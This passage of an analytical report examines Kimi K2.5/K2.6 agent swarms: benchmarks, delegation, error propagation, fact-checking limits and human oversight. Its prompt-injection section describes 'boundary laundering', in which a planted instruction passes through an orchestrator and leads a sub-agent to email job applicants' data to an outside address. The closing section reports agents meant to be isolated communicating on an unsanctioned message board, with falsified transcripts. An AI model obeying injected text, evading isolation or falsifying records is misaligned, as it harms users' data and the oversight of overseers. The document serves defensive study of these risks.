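Gao and colleagues tested K2.5 as an orchestrator in their own software, so the results are about the model and not about Agent Swarm as Moonshot runs it. K2.5 came ninth of ten:

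| Orchestrator | Average of eight tasks | Many documents | Software failures | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.49 | 48.82 | 10.00 | 38.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.51 | 46.90 | 5.50 | 31.67 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.62 | 29.50 | 7.05 | 35.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.81 | 22.53 | 8.82 | 12.05 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.15 | 21.56 | 0.00 | 11.32 |

K2.5 also came ninth on the document questions, although Moonshot had trained its orchestrator on long-document analysis. On wide search, it barely beat a much smaller Qwen model.

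In the test, K2.5 lacked much of what it had trained with. It had no tools, saw only part of the task, and had to use short descriptions to choose each sub-agent's model from a pool of mostly small, cheap ones. The poor result is therefore little evidence of how a swarm performs on Kimi.com, but it suggests that the coordinator could have similar trouble in Claw Groups, where it also has to choose among unfamiliar agents by their profiles.

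K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other orchestrator, but PARL may not be the reason. Qwen3.5-397B also ran far more than the rest, and Gao and colleagues suggest that both models adopt parallel execution more readily from the instructions in their prompts.

Another model graded each orchestrator on how well it divided the work, assigned it and merged the results. Merging consistently scored lowest, which fits the problem of mismatched definitions in the company table.

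### Delegating in parallel or in sequence

Gao and colleagues also compared the swarm with simpler methods on four of the tasks:

| Method | Many documents | Software failures | Long articles | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent (GPT-5-mini) | 18.20 | 1.02 | 33.43 | 6.32 |
| Best of several attempts (GPT-5-mini) | 20.68 | 0.00 | 34.35 | 17.69 |
| Several models voting | 34.92 | 0.00 | 36.79 | 26.66 |
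| Sub-agents one at a time (GPT-5.4) | 36.03 | 10.71 | 43.57 | 38.55 |
| Swarm (GPT-5.4) | 48.82 | 10.00 | 48.19 | 38.67 |

The swarm does six times as well as a single agent on wide search, but GPT-5.4 directs the swarm, while the single agent is GPT-5-mini, a small model. Much of the gap could come from having a better model in charge. The table doesn't include a single GPT-5.4 agent, which would have been the right comparison.

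The last two rows are more informative because GPT-5.4 is the main agent in both. AOrchestra, the system in the fourth row, creates sub-agents as it needs them but runs them in sequence. It did about as well as the swarm on wide search and software failures. With only 50 examples per task, differences of less than a point are not meaningful. The swarm did better on long articles and much better on the document questions.

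It's hard to see why running sub-agents at the same time would improve their answers about documents, so the two systems probably differ in other ways, such as how they write assignments or combine reports. On wide search, at least, the result suggests the gain in accuracy comes from delegating to agents with fresh contexts, while running them in parallel saves time. Moonshot's comparison of the swarm with a single agent can't separate the effects of delegating and running agents in parallel.

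Gao and colleagues then improved the swarm without training. They had models summarise records of earlier runs into general workflows, short practical tips and a profile of each sub-agent model's strengths and weaknesses, and added these to the orchestrator's instructions. Scores rose from 10.00 to 16.42 for finding software failures and from 48.19 to 54.65 for long articles. The notes came from GPT-5.4's runs but also helped four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 cases.

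Removing the profiles hurt performance more than removing either of the other two kinds of notes. Knowing what each worker is good at seems to matter a lot when the workers differ, which is also relevant to Claw Groups. Some of the gains may not carry over to new work, because the notes are based on records of SwarmBench runs and may partly reflect familiarity with its tasks.

### A desktop in 53 minutes

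In July 2026, a reporter for the Chinese technology site Leiphone asked K2.6 to build a polished version of Apple's macOS desktop that runs in a web browser (*Multi-Agent 实测*). The reporter told K2.6 to use several agents and to plan, develop, criticise the result, collect the criticisms and develop again.

K2.6 began with a plan that specified the programming tools, the folder structure, how the program would store its state, and the checks it had to pass. One agent then set up the project, a second built the desktop and its windows, and a third built the applications. When some software packages failed to install several times, K2.6 switched to a different cache folder and carried on.

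Three more agents worked in parallel to review the code, the user interface and the speed. Together they made 62 tool calls and used about 91,500 tokens. K2.6 sorted the problems they found by priority and fixed some of them, including a configuration error, trouble with dragging windows and inconsistent icons. After 53 minutes it had a working prototype with a menu bar, a dock and applications, such as a calculator and a terminal, that opened in overlapping windows.

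This is good evidence that K2.6 can follow a sensible division of labour on a real project. But the user had asked for several agents and set out the order of the work, so the test doesn't show whether K2.6 would have chosen to delegate. Leiphone predicted that a single agent would almost certainly have run out of context, but didn't try one. The three reviews together used little more than a third of K2.6's context window, so one agent could easily have done at least the reviews. The prototype also ran on the reporter's own machine, which suggests the reporter used a coding assistant rather than the Agent Swarm mode on Kimi.com.

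Doubleword's security audit also used K2.6 in a swarm that Doubleword designed. The outside reports clearly about Moonshot's swarm come from individual users, Sergey Alexashenko and Bitquyn, and neither ran a controlled comparison.

### The case against splitting work

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made the best-known argument against this kind of design in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, published in June 2025, before K2.5 came out. Yan imagines dividing the job of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird among sub-agents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine their work even though both misunderstood the task.

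Yan argued that giving both sub-agents the full request doesn't solve the problem, because each makes many small decisions about style and behaviour that the other can't see. Yan recommended that agents share their full histories and not just messages. For most developers, this meant using a single agent that works in sequence, with a separate model to condense its history on long tasks.

K2.5's swarm, with its isolated sub-agents and short final reports, does almost exactly what Yan warned against. This matters more when the subtasks have more decisions in common. Two sub-agents looking up founding years need to agree on little beyond what "founded" means, but if they are writing parts of the same program, they may need to agree on hundreds of details, many of which nobody thinks of until the work is under way.

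Anthropic described its own multi-agent research system in the same month. A lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal research test. But Anthropic also warned that the design suited tasks poorly if all the agents needed the same context or depended heavily on one another, and that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did. The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's post suggests, since Cognition was mainly building software and Anthropic was describing search.

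The controlled experiments by Kim and colleagues support this distinction, since a central coordinator helped with separable financial analysis but not with step-by-step planning.

Some projects are only partly separable, such as Leiphone's desktop. K2.6 made the shared decisions there first and then split the work, which answers part of Yan's objection. This works only for decisions the planner can foresee. The reviewers avoided the problem because they only read the program and reported on it. The orchestrator can settle a disagreement between reviewers before anything changes, whereas programmers who disagree may already have written incompatible code.

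### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell products that run several coding agents at once. Claude Code has built-in sub-agents and lets users define their own, while OpenAI describes its Codex app as a command centre for agents working in parallel. Both products resemble Kimi's swarm in use, but Zhang reviewed the companies' public material in May 2026 and found no disclosure of whether either had trained its models to coordinate.

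Anthropic's largest public experiment of this kind used no orchestrator. Sixteen copies of Claude worked together on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent chose its own next task and claimed it by writing a file to a shared folder. This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix, but when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, then had an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler handle a random selection. Different agents then ran into different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

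An orchestrator that could only add agents wouldn't have helped there, since sixteen agents were already accomplishing no more than one would. The problem had to be divided in a new way, and a person worked out how. PARL is supposed to teach an orchestrator to find such divisions, but the training tasks Moonshot describes mostly have obvious parts.

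## Errors, hostile web pages and human oversight

The orchestrator sees only each sub-agent's final message unless it opens the sources itself, so it may be unable to tell a careful report from a careless one. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, acknowledges in its discussion of training that a correct final answer "does not guarantee flawless subagent execution", and this is also true when the finished model works for a user.

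### A wrong staff number

Suppose one of the 100 companies in the table is Corvane Systems, which has 85 employees. A sub-agent opens an annual report that gives 1,240, the figure for Corvane's parent group. It misses the distinction and returns this line:

```
Corvane Systems | 2004 | Leeds | 1,240 | annual report | no doubts
```

The line has a source, a plausible number and no caveat, so little in it would prompt the orchestrator to check it. The script that joins the lists checks only that every company appears once. The wrong figure goes into the table, and if the user asked for a ranking by size, the ranking is wrong too.

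The other sub-agents have separate context windows and never see the 1,240, so the mistake can't affect their research. A single agent would keep the figure in context for the remaining lookups and might go on counting whole groups. Moonshot plans to let sub-agents communicate directly, which would weaken this protection.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the effects of planting factual errors in one agent's input and in the input shared by all agents. They tested six kinds of multi-agent system, running on three Qwen models, on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent received it.

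The smaller loss probably understates how much a swarm would lose when filling in a table. In many of these systems, several agents worked on the same question and could correct or outvote the one that had been misled. Only one agent in the swarm is researching Corvane, so its wrong figure stays in the table.

Errors in the shared instructions are a larger problem because they are hard to notice. If the shared definition of "staff" is wrong, all ten sub-agents start with the same error, so their rows agree and nothing in the table looks odd.

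### What a fact-checker can catch

A fact-checking sub-agent can open the source and catch mistakes such as swapped digits, a figure from the wrong year or a link to a page about another company. It would probably catch the Corvane mistake if it were told to check whether 1,240 covered the company or the whole group. If it were told only to check whether 1,240 was correct, it might open the same annual report, find the number and confirm it.

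In K2.5's published set-up, the checker is another copy of K2.5. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of self-checking with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged proposed answers in a fresh context, and on average the models accepted 71.0 per cent of the wrong ones. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself.

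Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much. In 79.0 per cent of cases, it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it. These rates probably don't apply to the company table, because medical images are a hard test and a staff number with a source should be easier to check. But they show that a second copy of a model isn't an independent checker just because it starts with a fresh context.

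More specific questions worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model turn the disagreement between two answers into one narrow question about the image, then answer that question without seeing the original two answers. The model then withdrew its acceptance of 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also of 12.1 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, the check would flag about one wrong row and eleven correct ones in a table with 5 wrong rows and 95 correct ones. The orchestrator should therefore recheck flagged rows rather than assume they are wrong.

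Asking many copies and averaging their answers helps less than one might expect. If N estimates have errors of equal variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / N)

Averaging 30 estimates would reduce the typical error by 82 per cent if the errors were independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between errors from the same model on one set of numerical estimates. At that correlation, the expected reduction is only about 5 per cent. In the paper's tests of teams of 30 on those estimates, the median reduction was 1.7 per cent.

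Errors from different models were less correlated, at 0.591, which is a reason to use another company's model as the checker, but the benefit may depend on which model is chosen. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7 per cent of them, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third company had no advantage over Opus checking its own work.

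Different models can also make the same mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so some matches would happen by chance. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributes most of the shared failures among copies of a model to hard questions. If Corvane's accounts don't make clear whom they count, a second model may be no better able to tell. A company register or a separate payroll figure would be more useful than another reading of the same page.

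### A page that redirects its reader

Suppose Corvane's website contains text telling AI agents to do something the user never requested. This is an indirect prompt injection. The page enters the sub-agent's context as ordinary text alongside its real instructions, and the model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text on the page.

If the sub-agent follows the injected text, it may falsify Corvane's row or misuse one of its tools. It may also copy the text into its final message. When the orchestrator assigns the doubtful row to a fact-checker, it includes the first sub-agent's answer in the prompt, so the injected text can reach the fact-checker as part of its assignment. The fact-checker may treat that assignment like a request from the user, as a sub-agent did in the *Black Myth: Wukong* run.

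*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this "boundary laundering" and demonstrates it with an orchestrator and two sub-agents. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database agent retrieved the applicants' details along with a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator passed a summary to the notification agent, which sent both the Slack message and the email.

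All three agents used a defence called CaMeL. In each agent, one model receives only the user's request and writes a fixed program of tool calls, while another, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted data. The defence worked within the database agent and the orchestrator, whose programs didn't change. It failed when the orchestrator put the summary into the notification agent's instructions, because CaMeL treats an agent's instructions as trusted.

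Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each:

| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with instructions and data sent separately | 0.0% |

Without protection, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to 36.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. Every attack that got past the individual defences used boundary laundering. The zeros apply only to the attacks in this test. The protection also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points, and sending data separately lowered it by another 3.2 points.

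CaMeL also has to plan its tool calls before reading the results, which may be difficult in a web search where each query depends on the pages already read. K2.5's `assign_task` has only one text field for the whole assignment, so the orchestrator can't send data separately from instructions. It could label quoted material as untrusted, but this would only work if the sub-agent followed the label.

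Attack success rates vary widely with the models and the attacks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that, in a six-agent test system, injections succeeded 43 per cent of the time through tool results, 31 per cent when passed between agents and 28 per cent when spread through the orchestrator. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and also met conditions for concealing it.

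Attacks by hostile web pages may rarely succeed, but the risk adds up when a swarm reads many pages, as it does with rare mistakes by sub-agents. If each hostile page has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63 per cent. A single agent reading the same pages would face the same risk, but a swarm can read far more pages in the time a user is willing to wait.

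### Narrow permissions

Dividing the work can also limit what a successful injection can do. A sub-agent that can only search and read can't delete a file or send an email, even if a page tells it to. Such narrow permissions don't have to make a system less capable. For their test, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools from an existing benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks among specialised sub-agents. With no attack, the five models completed an average of 71.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 71.0 per cent when one agent had all the tools.

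Kimi Code can set such limits, but K2.5's published delegation tools can't. Restricting the sub-agents also doesn't protect the orchestrator, which can browse, run code and delegate. A misleading report from a sub-agent therefore goes to the agent that can do the most damage. Without those tools, the orchestrator would be safer, but it couldn't open Corvane's annual report to check a figure itself.

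In a May 2026 survey, Zhang found that most defences for groups of agents were ad hoc measures such as filtering tool results and limiting permissions. Zhang found no published defence against malicious messages from a compromised agent. Zhang also notes that Moonshot hasn't publicly explained how it isolates each new sub-agent's environment, so outsiders can't tell what a compromised sub-agent could reach.

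### Testing the model and testing the swarm

Outside researchers have published a dedicated safety evaluation of K2.5, and others have since tested K3. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a model family unrelated to Kimi despite its name, used K3 for comparison on 88 chat safety tasks and 311 agent tasks, including prompt injections. It ran every model's agent tasks in the same software, so the results don't measure K3 in Moonshot's swarm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government bodies, covers what the model can do in cybersecurity, not how well it resists hostile pages.

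Good results for a single model wouldn't show that a swarm resists prompt injection, since boundary laundering succeeded even when every agent had its own defence. Testers could plant an injection on a page that one sub-agent reads, then count how often it changed that sub-agent's report, the orchestrator's next action and another sub-agent's work. They would also need to run a single agent on the same pages, to see whether separate contexts stop more attacks than delegation spreads.

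### Supervising hundreds of agents

A person can follow one agent's searches and stop the agent when it goes wrong. A K2.6 swarm can make 4,000 tool calls, which would take about 11 hours to review at ten seconds each. Most of the sub-agents in a large parallel group may have finished before the supervisor notices a problem with the first.

To intervene, the supervisor also has to know where the problem started. If the Corvane sub-agent misread one page, the supervisor can have that row rechecked. If the shared prompt defined "staff" wrongly, correcting Corvane's row leaves the other 99 unchanged, and the sub-agents need new instructions. Zhang compares this with credit assignment in training, because the supervisor has to find the decision that caused the problem and work out which later results depend on it. With K2.5's published tools, any correction would have to wait for the report or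 be given to a replacement sub-agent.

Checking a random sample of rows is more realistic than watching every step, but it is more likely to miss an isolated error than a common one. If five of the 100 rows are wrong, checking 20 has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only Corvane's row is wrong, the chance is 20 per cent. A supervisor can do better by also checking the rows that matter most and any that look unusual, such as one that lists 1,240 staff for a small company.

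A useful log would let the supervisor trace any figure back to its source. Zhang recommends recording agents' roles, their creation, messages, tool calls, costs and human interventions as linked events, with untrusted tool output logged separately. For the company table, the most useful records would be:

| Record | What it would help a reviewer find |
|---|---|
| Full text of every system prompt and assignment | Whether an error began in shared instructions, and who received them |
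| Saved copy of every page, with the time | Whether 1,240 referred to Corvane or its parent, and any injected text the site later removed |
| Every tool call and its result | What a redirected sub-agent actually did |
| Every final message, linked to the rows it supplied | Whether a figure changed when the orchestrator merged the reports |
| Human corrections, with the time | Which results came before a correction and may need redoing |

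Software can help search such a log, but the agent with the strangest output isn't always the source of the fault. Yu and colleagues disabled an agent and tried to identify it from the changes in each agent's behaviour. Picking the agent whose behaviour changed most was correct 43 per cent of the time. Subtracting the changes each agent inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77 per cent. The method needs a fault-free run for comparison, which someone making a table for the first time won't have.

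The log also has to be trustworthy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable. The incident is evidence about large groups of agents, not about Kimi, but any swarm would be easier to audit if its software saved the log where the agents couldn't change it.
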